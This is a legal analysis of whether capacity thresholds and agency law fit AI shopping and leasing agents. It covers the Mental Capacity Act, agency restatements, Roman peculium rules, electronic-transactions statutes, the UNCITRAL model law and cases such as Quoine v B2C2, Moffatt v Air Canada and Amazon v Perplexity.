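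The level of understanding required under *Beaney* depends on the donor's wealth as well as the size of the gift. A threshold for AI agents based only on price would leave out the user's wealth. A $24,000 lease is routine for a company that houses its staff but could ruin a student. The landlord may not know which kind of tenant is applying, but the user does and could set the agent's limits accordingly.

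### Whether risk should raise the bar

*Beaney* leaves it unclear whether the donor of a house needs a better understanding than the donor of a birthday present, or just has more to understand. Medical ethicists have debated a similar question for decades.

In *Deciding for Others* (1989), the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock defended a sliding scale, on which the ability required to make a decision rises with the stakes. Any test of capacity will wrongly stop some people who could have decided for themselves and wrongly let others harm themselves through decisions they lacked the capacity to make. The second mistake becomes worse as the possible harm grows, so Buchanan and Brock would require more ability when the stakes are higher.

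If riskier decisions require more capacity, a patient might have the capacity to accept a treatment but not to refuse it. This could happen with safe antibiotics for a dangerous infection, since accepting them carries little risk and refusing them could be fatal. Critics find this incoherent because both answers depend on the same facts about the same drug, and danger does not make a person any less able to understand them. They argue that a high risk may be a reason to overrule a patient, but that doctors should then admit they are overruling someone who has capacity.

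Kim and Berens, in *Risk-Sensitive Assessment of Decision-Making Capacity*, defend the sliding scale by treating ability as a score from 0 (someone in a coma) to 100. Some people are obviously competent and others obviously are not, but the cases in between are uncertain, and an assessor has to put the threshold somewhere. A fixed threshold in the middle ignores risk, so it excludes more competent people from low-risk decisions and lets more incompetent people make high-risk ones than a moving threshold would. On this account, the patient's score is the same whether they accept or refuse, and only the threshold changes. The critics could reply that a threshold that depends on the patient's answer no longer measures ability, so part of the dispute is about what "capacity" should mean.

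Another defence of risk-related standards keeps the threshold for capacity fixed but varies the evidence required. *Justifying risk-related standards of capacity via autonomy alone* (2021) bases this on the presumption that patients have capacity and on the standard of a reasonable person. Roughly, a patient who refuses a safe cure gives the doctor reason to doubt that presumption and look more closely, while a patient who accepts it does not. This view is harder to reconcile with the Mental Capacity Act, which sets the same standard of proof for every decision. Under the Act, risk matters mainly because serious consequences are part of what the person has to understand.

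The objection is much weaker for software. Letting an AI agent turn down a lease but not sign one wrongs nobody, and the user can still sign it personally. A regulator could also raise both the pass mark and the amount of evidence required. An agent that handles 100 trial leases without a mistake could still have a true error rate of nearly 3%. That may be acceptable for buying vacuum cleaners but too high for signing leases, and showing a lower rate takes more trials.

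### The disability-rights challenge

Some disability-rights advocates want to abolish functional tests. Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities requires states to recognise that disabled people have legal capacity "on an equal basis with others". In 2014 the UN committee that monitors the convention concluded that states may not deny anyone legal capacity because of poor decision-making skills. It argued that authorities apply functional tests to disabled people in a discriminatory way, and that assessors cannot accurately judge what goes on in another person's mind, as the tests require.

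The committee wants states to stop letting others decide for disabled people and instead support them in making their own decisions. A supporter might explain a lease in plain language, talk through the options or interpret the person's gestures, but the person still makes the decision. If real efforts fail to establish what the person wants, the committee accepts a decision based on the best interpretation of their will and preferences.

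JB's lawyers relied on Article 12. The UK Supreme Court answered that there was no separate standard for disabled people, because everyone must have a partner's consent. It also declined to examine whether the UK had breached a treaty that Parliament has not made part of domestic law. *A Local Authority v JB*, a commentary from the London barristers' chambers 39 Essex Chambers, suggests asking whether everyone should be able to understand the information. If so, holding a disabled person to that standard is not discriminatory.

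That answer explains the content of the test well, but it is weaker on who has to take it. A man with no impairment who shared JB's beliefs about consent could be prosecuted if he acted on them, but he could not lack capacity under the Act.

Defenders of the Act can also point out that it already requires support before anyone may conclude that a person lacks capacity. The remaining disagreement is about people who cannot make a decision even with support. Under the Act, somebody else usually decides in their best interests. Defenders worry that without this power, a person who cannot follow any explanation would be easy to exploit. However, the protection depends on the quality of the assessments, and assessors do not always agree.

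Contract law faces a similar complaint. The American incapacity defence may do more harm than good to the disabled people it is meant to protect. For example, businesses could avoid customers who might later cancel. Jotwell, a site where legal scholars review recent work, discusses an article by Sean Scott on the defence.

Article 12 is relevant to people who use AI agents for support, though it gives software no right to decide anything. An agent that explains a lease in simple words and fills in the forms may let a disabled tenant rent a flat without a guardian. A capacity threshold that barred the agent from acting would remove that help, whereas one that required the tenant's confirmation before the lease is signed would keep most of it.

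### Which elements could apply to software

A tester could check several parts of these legal tests in an AI agent without taking a view on whether it has a mind. For the twelve-month lease, the checks might look like this:

| Element of the legal tests | Behaviour a tester could check |
|---|---|
| Understanding the relevant information | The agent correctly answers questions about the total rent, early exit and pets, using leases it has not met before |
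| Retaining it | After forty listings, the agent still applies the user's budget and remembers the dog |
| Using or weighing it | The agent's choice changes when the user may have to move for work, but not when the listings appear in a different order |
| Communicating the decision | The agent tells the user which flat it has chosen, and on what terms, before signing |
| Recognising the need for advice | The agent stops and asks about a clause that the instructions do not cover |
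| Acting on what it has understood (the volitional test) | The agent does not sign a lease that it has just described as unsuitable |

Other elements presuppose a mind or an impairment:

- The Mental Capacity Act requires an impairment of the mind or brain, and section 15 of the Restatement requires a mental illness or defect. These conditions stop courts from interfering with adults who are merely foolish. An AI agent has no healthy state to compare it with, and a regulator would care that it failed, whatever the cause.
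- The presumption of capacity and the right to make unwise decisions protect a person's freedom to run their own life. With an AI agent, that freedom belongs to the user.
- Understanding, in the everyday sense, is something that happens in a mind. Courts infer it from what people say and do, and the inference is fairly safe because someone who can explain one clause of a lease can usually cope with the next. It is less safe with software, which may explain the early-exit clause perfectly and then enter the wrong moving-in date.

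## How little ability the law demands of an agent

In most of the United States, a 12-year-old who buys a vacuum cleaner for herself can cancel the purchase. But if her aunt sends her to buy one for the aunt, the purchase binds the aunt, who cannot cancel it on the grounds that the buyer was 12. The girl understands the purchase equally well in both cases. Under agency law, whether a contract can be enforced depends on the capacity of the person it would bind, and hardly at all on the capacity of the person who makes it. This is awkward for anyone who wants a capacity threshold for AI agents, because an AI agent, like the girl, makes contracts for someone else.

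### Capacity in the principal and almost none in the agent

The Restatement (Third) of Agency is the main US summary of these rules. Under section 3.04, as set out in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), people have capacity to act as principals if, at the time the agent acts, they would have capacity to do the same thing in person. A minor who buys something through an agent therefore keeps the protection that minors have. Section 3.05 requires far less of the agent, since any person can ordinarily be given the power to affect someone else's legal relations.

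The Indian Contract Act of 1872 (India Code) has a similar pair of rules. Section 183 allows only adults of sound mind to employ an agent, while section 184 allows any person to become an agent as far as the principal and third persons are concerned. The Montana Code Annotated's *Who may appoint an agent, who may be an agent* (2025) provides more simply that "any person may be an agent."

Legal systems disagree more about minors as principals. Montana and India do not let them appoint agents. In England, Lord Denning declared in 1953 that a minor's appointment of an agent had always been void. He retreated from this view in 1970, holding that a minor who can lawfully do something binding in person can appoint an agent to do it (O'Hare, 1970, *Agency, Infancy and Incapacity*). Under either approach, a teenager could probably get out of most purchases made through a shopping app.

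Under section 165 of the German Civil Code, in the Federal Ministry of Justice's translation, an agent's declarations are no less effective because the agent has limited capacity to contract. Minors can therefore be agents from the age of seven. A six-year-old cannot be an agent but can carry a signed order to a shop. German lawyers call such a child a messenger, because the declaration is the sender's own. An AI agent that submits an order its user has fully specified resembles the messenger, while one that chooses a flat for its user is doing an agent's work. Common-law writers set the minimum by ability instead of age. According to O'Hare, a minor can be an agent if they have enough mental capacity to form the intentions that the contract requires.

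### Binding the principal and answering to the principal

An agent's capacity does affect who can sue the agent. Under section 3.05 of the Restatement, it determines the extent of the agent's duties to the principal or to third parties. Similarly, under section 184 of the Indian Act, an agent who is a minor or of unsound mind can bind the principal but is not responsible to the principal under the Act.

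Suppose the girl buys a vacuum cleaner that does not fit her aunt's sockets. The aunt owes the store the price and generally cannot recover it from her niece. O'Hare thinks a principal could hold a minor liable only for breaching the duties of loyalty that come with an agent's position, which might cover a girl who secretly kept the change but not one who chose badly. If the girl had no authority to buy anything, the store may also be unable to recover its loss from her. An adult agent implicitly promises the other side that the authority exists, and is liable if it doesn't. O'Hare argues that a minor could defend such a claim unless it amounted to deceit, and section 179 of the German code also generally exempts agents with limited capacity from liability.

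Agency law also treats skill as a duty. Under section 212 of the Indian Act, agents must show as much skill as people in similar business generally have, unless the principal has notice that they lack it. In one of the statute's illustrations, an insurance broker leaves the usual clauses out of a ship's policy and must compensate the principal when the ship sinks, but the broker's incompetence doesn't make the policy void.

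Software cannot owe this duty, so a tenant whose AI agent overlooked the lack of an early-exit clause would need a claim against the company that supplied it. If courts applied the exception for principals who have notice by analogy, that would be a problem, because a developer could point to its standard warning that the AI makes mistakes. Harshita Singh Patel (2026), in *Law Of Agency And AI Agent*, reads section 184 as referring to human beings but thinks Indian law can still trace an AI agent's acts to its user. If the agent goes beyond its instructions, she wants courts to consider its technical competence, the user's directions and what the other side knew. Courts would then consider competence only after something had gone wrong.

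### Roman ships and the peculium

Roman law let slaves, whom it treated as property, bind their owners. The rules survive in the Digest, a sixth-century collection of jurists' writings that Scott translated in *The Digest or Pandects* (1932). A shipowner who put a master in charge of a vessel was liable on the master's contracts. The master could be free or a slave, and of any age, because in Scott's translation of the jurist Ulpian the owner "has himself only to blame" for the appointment. Ulpian's other reason was that people often had no time to look into a ship's master before dealing with him.

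The shipowner's liability had limits. An owner who appointed a master to carry vegetables or hemp was not liable if the master leased out the ship to carry marble. Lenders also had to take some care. A loan for repairs bound the owner only if the ship needed them, and the jurist Africanus doubted the claim of a lender who advanced the price of a sail on an island where nobody could get one. Similarly, a store that receives an AI agent's order for forty vacuum cleaners for a one-bedroom flat might not deserve to hold the user to the purchase.

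A slave could also trade with a peculium, a fund that the owner had set apart. It could include goods, land and debts due from other people, though it still belonged to the owner, who could take it back. The slave's creditors could sue the owner, but generally only up to the value of the fund after the owner had deducted whatever the slave owed him. If the fund held 100 gold coins and the slave owed 30 to the owner and 90 to a supplier, the supplier could recover at most 70. This cap did not apply if the owner had run the fund down by fraud or had ordered the transaction.

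Roman jurists ignored a slave's age when his owner had put him in charge of a ship, but took some account of it when he traded on a fund of his own, the peculium. If the slave had not reached puberty, the creditor could claim on the peculium only if it had grown in value.

With a peculium of $2,000, the $24,000 lease would still be valid, but the landlord could claim no more than $2,000 from the tenant. The peculium protects the tenant by shifting most of the loss to the landlord, rather than by denying the contract validity as the pocket-money rule does. A landlord would want to see the balance before handing over the keys, and might well refuse the tenant.

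The Roman rules are useful as an example of a design that worked, but not as legal authority. In *A Theory of Agency Law*, Dalley (2011) sees no good evidence that modern agency law descends from them, and considers ancient Rome too unlike modern society for its use of a rule to justify keeping that rule today. Slaves were also people with ordinary human understanding, so the Romans did not design their rules for agents with abilities as uneven as software's.

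### Whether the reasons for the low bar apply to software

Ulpian held the owner responsible for choosing that particular master. In Dalley's broader view, anyone who acts through an agent gets the benefits and so must bear the foreseeable consequences, however carefully they chose the agent.

Ulpian's reason is weak for most consumers. An aunt has known her niece for years, whereas a shopper choosing between AI agents knows only the brand, the price and perhaps a few reviews, and the developer may replace the underlying model a week later. The reason is stronger for a company that can test an agent before letting it order stock. USLegal's *Appointing an Agent*, a weak source because it is a summary on a commercial forms site, describes a US rule that a principal who knowingly appoints a mentally impaired agent cannot use the impairment as an excuse. A principal who did not know might therefore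 be able to use it, but any relief for the user would shift the loss to a store that knew even less about the agent.

Dalley's reason also applies to consumers, who save the time they would have spent shopping, but it covers only foreseeable errors. Anyone can foresee that an agent might buy a vacuum cleaner with the wrong plug. Whether an ordinary user should foresee that an agent will invent an income figure to give a landlord is more debatable, though it becomes less so as the news reports more such errors.

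Principals can also watch their agents and dismiss them. In some ways this is easier with software, which can record every page it opens and request approval before it pays. The user can stop it by unlinking a card. But a user who reads all the records saves little time, and the software can complete a bad purchase before anyone looks. The threat of dismissal makes human agents careful because they want to keep their jobs. One cancelled subscription gives a developer little reason to change the software, although thousands might.

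In Dalley's account, agency law also makes third parties willing to deal with agents. Without it, they would insist on dealing with someone who could prove they were the principal. This applies fully to AI agents, since a store that had to judge each one's ability before accepting an order would probably block them all. That is a strong argument against making a purchase's validity depend on the agent's ability. It is a much weaker argument against testing agents before developers release them, because such testing would leave the store with nothing to assess.

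### The ability hidden in the rules on authority

Agency law's definition of authority does require one ability of agents, which is to form a reasonable belief about what the principal wants. Under section 2.01 of the Restatement, an agent has actual authority if, when acting, the agent reasonably believes that the principal wants the act done, based on what the principal has communicated. Section 2.02, quoted in Open Casebook's *Agency Law*, explains what counts as reasonable. If the agent knows what the principal meant by an instruction, it is reasonable to follow that meaning. Otherwise the agent must read the instruction as a reasonable person in the same position would, given the context.

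An agent must therefore be able to interpret instructions. If the user has mentioned that every room in the flat has thick carpet, "buy a vacuum cleaner for up to $200" does not authorise a model made for hard floors. The agent must also notice when an instruction is out of date. Under section 3.09, authority ends when circumstances change so much that the agent should reasonably conclude the principal would no longer agree. Suppose the user accepts a job in another city on Monday, and an agent with access to the user's email signs the local lease on Tuesday. A human agent who had read that email would probably have lost actual authority by then. Section 214 of the Indian Act requires agents to seek instructions in cases of difficulty, which they can do only if they recognise the difficulty.

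The ability an agent needs depends on how much the instruction leaves open, not on the price. Almost anyone can follow an instruction to sign a particular lease at a particular rent. Finding a flat the user will like requires understanding the user well, even if the flat is cheap. A threshold for AI agents could depend on this discretion as well as the stakes. An agent might then be allowed to sign a lease the user had read, but not to choose one alone.

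Philosophers dispute whether software can believe anything. The Restatement's commentary treats computer programs as tools instead of agents, a position its lead author, Deborah DeMott, has defended. A tester could avoid the philosophical dispute by giving an AI agent and a group of people the same messages from a user and comparing what each took the user to want.

The principal may be bound despite a misreading, because the store may be able to rely on apparent authority. A human agent would then have breached the duty under section 8.09 to act only within actual authority, and the principal could claim against that agent. The user of an AI agent again depends on having a claim against the supplier.

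### Where the law does screen representatives

Lawmakers have set stricter conditions for representatives whose principals may be unable to supervise them. O'Hare notes that a minor may hold an ordinary power of attorney. In England and Wales, a lasting power of attorney can continue after the person who made it loses capacity, and the Mental Capacity Act has stricter rules on who may hold one. A bankrupt person can be an attorney for health and welfare, but not for property and money. The attorney must be either a human being aged at least 18 or a trust corporation, a type of company authorised to manage other people's property, so an AI agent could not be appointed.

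Neither condition measures ability directly. Age is a rough substitute for judgement. Bankruptcy may suggest that the attorney manages money poorly, but it also means a claim against the attorney for misusing the funds could be worthless. The Act adds safeguards that do not depend on the attorney's qualities. An independent person must certify that the maker understands the document, the Office of the Public Guardian must register it before anyone can use it, and the attorney may make only limited gifts unless a court allows more.

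The rule on bankruptcy probably transfers to software better than the one on age. An AI agent has no money of its own, but a regulator could require developers to carry insurance before they sell agents that sign leases.

Representatives cannot make some decisions for another person. Under section 3.04 of the Restatement, if an act is not delegable, an agent's performance of it does not count as the principal's. Other laws determine which acts are not delegable. Under the Mental Capacity Act, nobody can consent to marriage or sex, or decide how to vote, for a person who lacks capacity. An attorney cannot make a will for someone else either, although the Court of Protection can. Another person may sign a will in the maker's presence and at their direction, but the signer makes no decisions.

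These bars on delegation do not depend on the agent's competence. Even an excellent lawyer cannot consent to marriage on a client's behalf. A legislature could put home leases in the same category and bar AI agents from signing them, regardless of their test results. This would hurt people who cannot search for a home or handle the paperwork themselves.

Under section 190 of the Indian Contract Act, an agent who has agreed to do something personally cannot lawfully employ someone else to do it, unless trade custom allows delegation or the work requires it. If courts extended that rule to software, a relocation adviser hired for her skill at spotting damp walls could not let an AI agent choose her client's flat.

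### When the principal loses capacity

Someone who was well when they set up an AI agent may later become unable to supervise it. Suppose a healthy 70-year-old woman tells an agent to reorder her groceries, renew her subscriptions and replace any appliance that breaks. Three years later she has dementia and can no longer supervise the agent, but it is still buying things for her.

Under section 3.08 of the Restatement, a principal's loss of capacity ends the agent's actual authority only once the agent has notice that the loss is permanent or that a court has found the principal incapable. An agent could therefore keep acting through a few weeks of the principal's delirium. Apparent authority can last longer, because under section 3.11 it ends when a store can no longer reasonably believe that the agent is authorised. A store that sees only the usual account and card has no reason to doubt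 this.

English judges faced similar facts in *Drew v Nunn* (1879). A man had let a tradesman know that his wife could buy on his behalf, then became insane, and she continued to order goods. The court held him liable for the price because the tradesman did not know of his illness. In *Yonge v Toynbee* (1910), solicitors went on defending a client in court without knowing that he had become insane. The Court of Appeal held that their authority had ended anyway and made them pay the other side's costs. The Restatement is more lenient toward agents who do not know that the person they act for has lost capacity.

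The position may be more complicated in the United States, because the principal's capacity at the time the agent acts matters under Section 3.04. The woman's family could therefore argue that she can cancel the purchases, even if the agent still had authority to make them.

The requirement of notice works reasonably well with human agents, because a human assistant would hear the woman repeat herself or ask for things she already owned. An AI agent might hold better evidence, such as four orders for the same kettle or an emailed letter from a memory clinic. But it is unclear whether a court would treat information in the agent's files as notice, or would require someone to tell the company that runs it. Asking her to reconfirm her instructions every few months would be a poor safeguard, since a person with dementia may simply press yes.

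Stopping immediately could also cause harm, for example if the agent let her home insurance lapse. Under section 209 of the Indian Act, an agent whose principal dies or becomes of unsound mind must take all reasonable steps to protect the interests entrusted to them. Section 3.08 of the Restatement allows a written instrument to continue an agent's authority after the principal loses capacity. But a clause in an app's terms of service probably should not be enough, given the safeguards around lasting powers of attorney.

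Under Roman law, an owner who became insane could not grant a new peculium, but Scott's translation shows that an existing one remained in place, and creditors could sue the owner's guardian up to its value. A prepaid budget that did not refill automatically could work similarly for the woman with dementia. Her groceries would keep arriving until the money ran out, and her family would know the most that the agent could spend.

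## Statutes and court cases on commitments made by software

Agency law at least requires a human agent to form a reasonable belief about what the principal wants, but the statutes on contracts made by software have no such requirement. Legislators wrote these statutes mainly to stop people from escaping a contract on the grounds that a machine had made it. The statutes bind the user of a bad shopping agent as firmly as the user of a good one. Some of the rules give relief for mistakes, but only depending on what people knew, expected or had a chance to check.

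### Electronic agents in American law

The Uniform Law Commission, which drafts statutes for US states to adopt, produced the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* in 1999. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, a commentary by the law firm Proskauer. The Act defines an "electronic agent" as a program that acts without a person reviewing each step. Both an AI shopping agent and an online store's checkout software fit that definition.

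Section 14 of the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act*, as enacted by the Michigan Legislature (2000), allows two electronic agents to form a contract between their users even if nobody knew what the programs were doing or looked at the terms. A human and an electronic agent can also form a contract, for example when a shopper clicks a button knowing that the store's software will then complete the sale. According to the official comments, the necessary intention comes from programming and using the machine. So a shopper whose agent orders a vacuum cleaner cannot get out of the purchase by proving that they were asleep at the time.

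Section 14 removes an objection to the contract, but who is a party to it depends on section 9, which attributes an electronic record or signature to a person if it was that person's act. According to the comments, a person's acts include those of their electronic agent, which is their tool. The drafters wrote in 1999 that programs might one day act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and they left judges to interpret the definition of an electronic agent accordingly. Nothing in the Act makes the result depend on how well such a program works.

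The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 has a similar rule with an express condition. Under section 7001(h) of the U.S. Code's *Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce* (2004), nobody may deny a contract legal effect solely because an electronic agent was involved, so long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". E-SIGN does not define attribution, so judges have to decide it under other law, usually state law.

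The condition gives a shopper some room to argue that a purchase far outside their instructions was not attributable to them. But that argument is about the agent's authority to act for the shopper rather than its ability. A poor agent would meet the condition if it did what its user set it up to do, and even an excellent one might fail if a thief had hijacked it.

Uganda's *Electronic Transactions Act* (2011) is more explicit that a party using an electronic agent is generally bound, whether or not it reviewed what the agent did. Someone who deals with an electronic agent is bound only if a person representing them could have reviewed the terms beforehand. This protection again depends on a chance to read the terms, regardless of how capable the software is.

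### Mistakes that an individual can undo

Section 10 of the US uniform act lets individuals undo some mistakes. Suppose a shopper types 11 instead of 1 on a store's order page, and the store's software offers no chance to prevent or correct the error. The shopper can undo the order if they tell the store promptly after discovering the mistake, take reasonable steps to return the goods, and have not used or benefited from them. The store cannot remove this right in its terms and conditions, but it can easily prevent the problem by showing a page where the buyer checks the order before confirming it.

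This right covers an error the individual makes when dealing with someone else's electronic agent. If the shopper's own AI agent enters 11, the official comments treat that as a system error, which generally leaves the shopper with the ordinary law of mistake. In the United States, that law usually helps a party who alone was mistaken only if the other side caused the mistake or had reason to know of it, or if enforcing the contract would be unconscionable.

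The shopper could object that if a store can treat the agent's clicks as the shopper's own, it should have to treat the agent's mistakes the same way. This argument has some force because section 9 relies on the idea that the agent is merely a tool, and a person who mistypes because of a faulty keyboard has still mistyped. A judge who accepted the argument would still have to decide whether a confirmation page shown only to the agent gave the shopper an opportunity to correct the error. If it did, section 10 would rarely help anyone who uses an AI agent, because most stores show such a page.

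### Attribution under the UN model law

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024 and later published the text with a guide explaining each article (UNCITRAL, 2025). A model law binds nobody until a state enacts it, and as of early December 2026 no state appears to have done so.

The model law covers any computer system that can act without human review or intervention. It expressly includes non-deterministic systems, such as many AI agents. Article 5 protects contracts made by such systems much as section 14 does. The drafters avoided the word "decision" in that article because it might imply that software has a will. In their view, a person decides and the system generates the outcome.

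Under Article 7, any procedure the parties have agreed on for attributing the system's actions applies, for example one set out in a contract between them or in the rules of an online marketplace they have accepted. Otherwise, Article 7 attributes the action to the person who uses the system for that purpose. Nobody can defeat attribution solely by showing that the outcome was unexpected.

According to the guide, a judge should assess the circumstances objectively to identify the person with the strongest link to the action. Relevant factors include who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited from the action. The user does not have to know about each step. The list of factors is not exhaustive, but it does not include ability.

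The control factor could be hard to apply to consumers' AI agents. A shopper may type one sentence and leave everything else to settings the developer chose, which arguably gives the developer more control over the purchase. The guide largely rules out this argument by stating that article 7 is not concerned with who operates the system, since the operator may be a company offering it as a service. The shopper remains the user. The model law neither creates a claim against that company nor affects any claim the shopper already has.

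### Actions that the user could not have expected

Article 8 is optional because some drafters of the model law thought that existing contract law could already deal with unexpected actions, and that a separate rule might interfere with it. Under article 8, the counterparty may not rely on a system's action if the user could not reasonably have expected the action and the counterparty knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. The parties can agree to a different rule.

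The guide applies article 8 to programming errors, outside interference, and systems that work as designed but produce a surprising result. Whether the user could have expected the action depends on factors such as the type of transaction and the parties' previous dealings. Information about how the system works may also count, although the guide notes that a user might not understand it. If both conditions are met, the counterparty may lose the whole contract or only a particular term. In Patel's example of the replacement household product, a judge could in principle uphold the purchase and strike out the recurring subscription.

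Article 8 resembles the English rule on incapable adults, because the contract stands unless the other side had some warning. Under the English rule, a seller who knows that a customer has severe dementia may lose every sale made to that customer while the condition lasts. Under article 8, however, the seller must have had reason to know that the user did not expect the particular action, so knowing that an agent is generally unreliable may not be enough.

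An incapable adult also does not have to show that the bargain came as a surprise, whereas article 8 protects only users who could not reasonably have expected what happened. The worse an agent's reputation, the more its user should expect errors, and the harder it becomes to use article 8. A public list of agents that had failed a test on leases, for example, would warn the tenant who chose one of them as well as the landlord, making it harder for that tenant to use article 8. Capacity rules work the other way round, since people who understand less have a stronger claim to protection.

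Article 8 also depends on what the counterparty knew, which is hard to establish if the counterparty is using software too. For example, no human at a large online store reads an order for one vacuum cleaner. UNCITRAL considered a rule for identifying a party's state of mind from how its system was designed and put into operation, but left the question to judges, partly because legal systems differ so much on when a state of mind matters.

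### The European Law Institute's rules and draft terms

The European Law Institute, an association that proposes law reforms, adopted model rules on consumers' digital assistants in 2025. The rules are proposals for legislation, so consumers cannot yet rely on them. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) explains that they cover both the contract under which a consumer obtains the assistant and the effects of using it. A shopper whose assistant bought the wrong vacuum cleaner might base a claim against the assistant's supplier on that contract.

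Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner are also drafting contract terms that businesses could use without waiting for legislation. The institute's governing bodies have not approved their working draft of 28 May 2026. It is intended for contracts between businesses and for online marketplaces that businesses use. The terms would need changes before businesses could use them with consumers, partly because consumer law restricts unfair terms.

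One of the draft's definitions comes close to a capacity threshold. It lets the parties decide which automated systems are "eligible" for use under their contract, either by naming them or by setting technical or functional requirements. A property company and a housing agency could therefore require any AI agent that signs leases to pass a test on early-exit clauses, though the draft does not suggest such a test.

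The draft gives the parties three ways to deal with a contract made by an ineligible system. They can leave the matter to general law, treat the use of an ineligible system as a breach of contract, or hold the user to whatever the system did and make the user compensate the other side for any loss. Under the third option, they can also stop the user from relying on the rule about unexpected outcomes. The business that chose the unsuitable system then bears the penalty, and its counterparty can keep the deal.

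The parties can also define an unexpected outcome themselves, for example as an action that falls outside the purposes set in the contract, was unreasonable to expect, or goes beyond limits the user set in the system. The contract might then release the user automatically or only after prompt notice. In another version, the user can object and the two businesses review the action together. Unlike article 8, the versions that release the user do not depend on what the seller knew. That is easier to justify between businesses that have agreed to the risk beforehand than in a sale to a stranger.

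### Quoine v B2C2 and the programmer's knowledge

In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal considered contracts that computer programs had made without human involvement. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore, and B2C2 traded on it with an automated program. In April 2017, an oversight by Quoine stopped its own quoting program from placing new orders, leaving the exchange with too few orders to show a normal price. B2C2's program had a fallback price for that situation of 10 bitcoin per ether, another cryptocurrency, which was about 250 times the market rate.

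Two other customers had been trading on borrowed funds. The exchange's software wrongly classified their collateral as insufficient and automatically bought ether for them at B2C2's price. B2C2 received more than 3,000 bitcoin. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, although its terms said completed orders were irreversible. B2C2 sued.

Quoine argued that the trades were void because the buyers had made a mistake that B2C2 should not be allowed to exploit. The judges rejected this four to one and held Quoine liable for breach of contract. The buyers' mistake was about how the exchange would operate, not about the terms of the trades. The majority also held that when programs trade with each other, the knowledge that counts is the programmer's, from the time of writing the program until the contract is formed. B2C2's programmer had set the fallback price to protect the company if market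 data failed, and had not expected a trade at that price to happen only through another party's mistake.

The dissenting judge, Lord Mance, would have considered what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. Such a trader would have realised at once that something had gone badly wrong. His approach would protect people better against absurd results, but traders would not know whether an automated sale was final until somebody had looked at it.

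The majority relied on the programs being deterministic, meaning they always gave the same output for the same input. Such a program can do only what the programmer set it to do, so it is reasonable to look for knowledge in the programmer's mind. But an AI agent's developer writes no rule for the particular vacuum cleaner and usually never learns of the order. The user knows about the instruction but did not design the agent. *Quoine* therefore confirms that programs can bind the people who use them, but leaves open whose knowledge would count if an AI agent exploited another party's pricing error.

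### Moffatt v Air Canada and a chatbot's false statement

*Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024) involved a much smaller sum. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. The answer linked to a page stating that the airline did not give the reduction after travel. Air Canada refused him a refund, and Moffatt took the dispute to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims online.

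Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from the chatbot. The tribunal took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which it called a remarkable submission. It found that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website and that customers had no reason to trust one part of it more than another. The tribunal awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

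The tribunal decided Moffatt v. Air Canada as a claim for negligent misrepresentation. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make sure its chatbot was accurate, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the chatbot. It did not find that the chatbot had made a contract, though the decision is often cited as proof that a company must honour what its chatbot promises. The tribunal's decisions also do not bind courts.

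In *Moffatt*, the quality of the software was relevant because the airline owed the customer a duty of care. A business that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might have a better defence to a similar claim. This gives businesses a reason to test, but the tribunal assessed the airline's conduct after the loss had occurred, and the customer's protection comes from compensation.

### Amazon v Perplexity and access to a website

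In *Amazon v Perplexity* (2026), the most prominent ruling on an AI shopping agent so far, the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit interpreted the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (a federal anti-hacking statute) and a similar Californian law. The ruling did not concern whether a purchase is binding.

Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with an optional AI assistant that can shop on Amazon. Amazon told Perplexity to keep the assistant out of its store and tried to block it. SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026) explains that Perplexity chose not to have the browser identify itself in a way that would show when a user had turned the assistant on. Amazon sued in November 2025, and in March 2026 a district judge ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant out of Amazon accounts. The appeals court set that order aside on 4 August.

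The result depended on how the assistant works. Comet runs on the user's computer and requests pages from Amazon like any other browser. The assistant takes screenshots, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. The hacking statute applies to a person who "accesses" a computer without authorisation, and the judges held that the user was the person accessing Amazon's computers.

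The judges also found that the assistant itself could not be the one gaining access. However advanced it was, they wrote, it was "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, 2026). Perplexity had compared the assistant to a browser that fills in a customer's address, while Amazon replied that it behaved more like a human shopper. Rijo notes in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (2026) that the judges did not settle this disagreement. They did not need to decide how capable or independent the assistant was.

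The judges also interpreted the statute narrowly because it creates crimes as well as civil claims. If using the assistant counted as unauthorised access, ordinary shoppers might face prosecution for helping it.

The judges expressly declined to set a general rule that users are responsible for what their AI agents do. As McCarthy reports, they wrote that they were not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI", and they left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the assistant's actions in other contexts, including tort. They ruled only on whether Amazon was likely to win, based on the evidence available at an early stage. A store that wanted to hold a shopper to an unwanted order would still have to prove a contract under the rules on formation and attribution.

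Even on access, the ruling may not cover every AI agent. The law firm Wilson Sonsini's analysis, *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), advises developers to avoid direct connections between their own systems and the websites their tools visit. A court might therefore rule differently on an agent that browses from its developer's servers, although the shopper would notice little difference. The judges added in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. A shopper whose agent breaks those terms might lose their account or face a claim for breach of contract.

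Amazon asked for a rehearing. MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026) reports that a software industry association supported the request, arguing that the decision made it unclear when an AI agent's operator is responsible for what the agent does. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the appeals court denied the request on 10 September. The case can now continue in the district court, and there appears to have been no later ruling as of early December.

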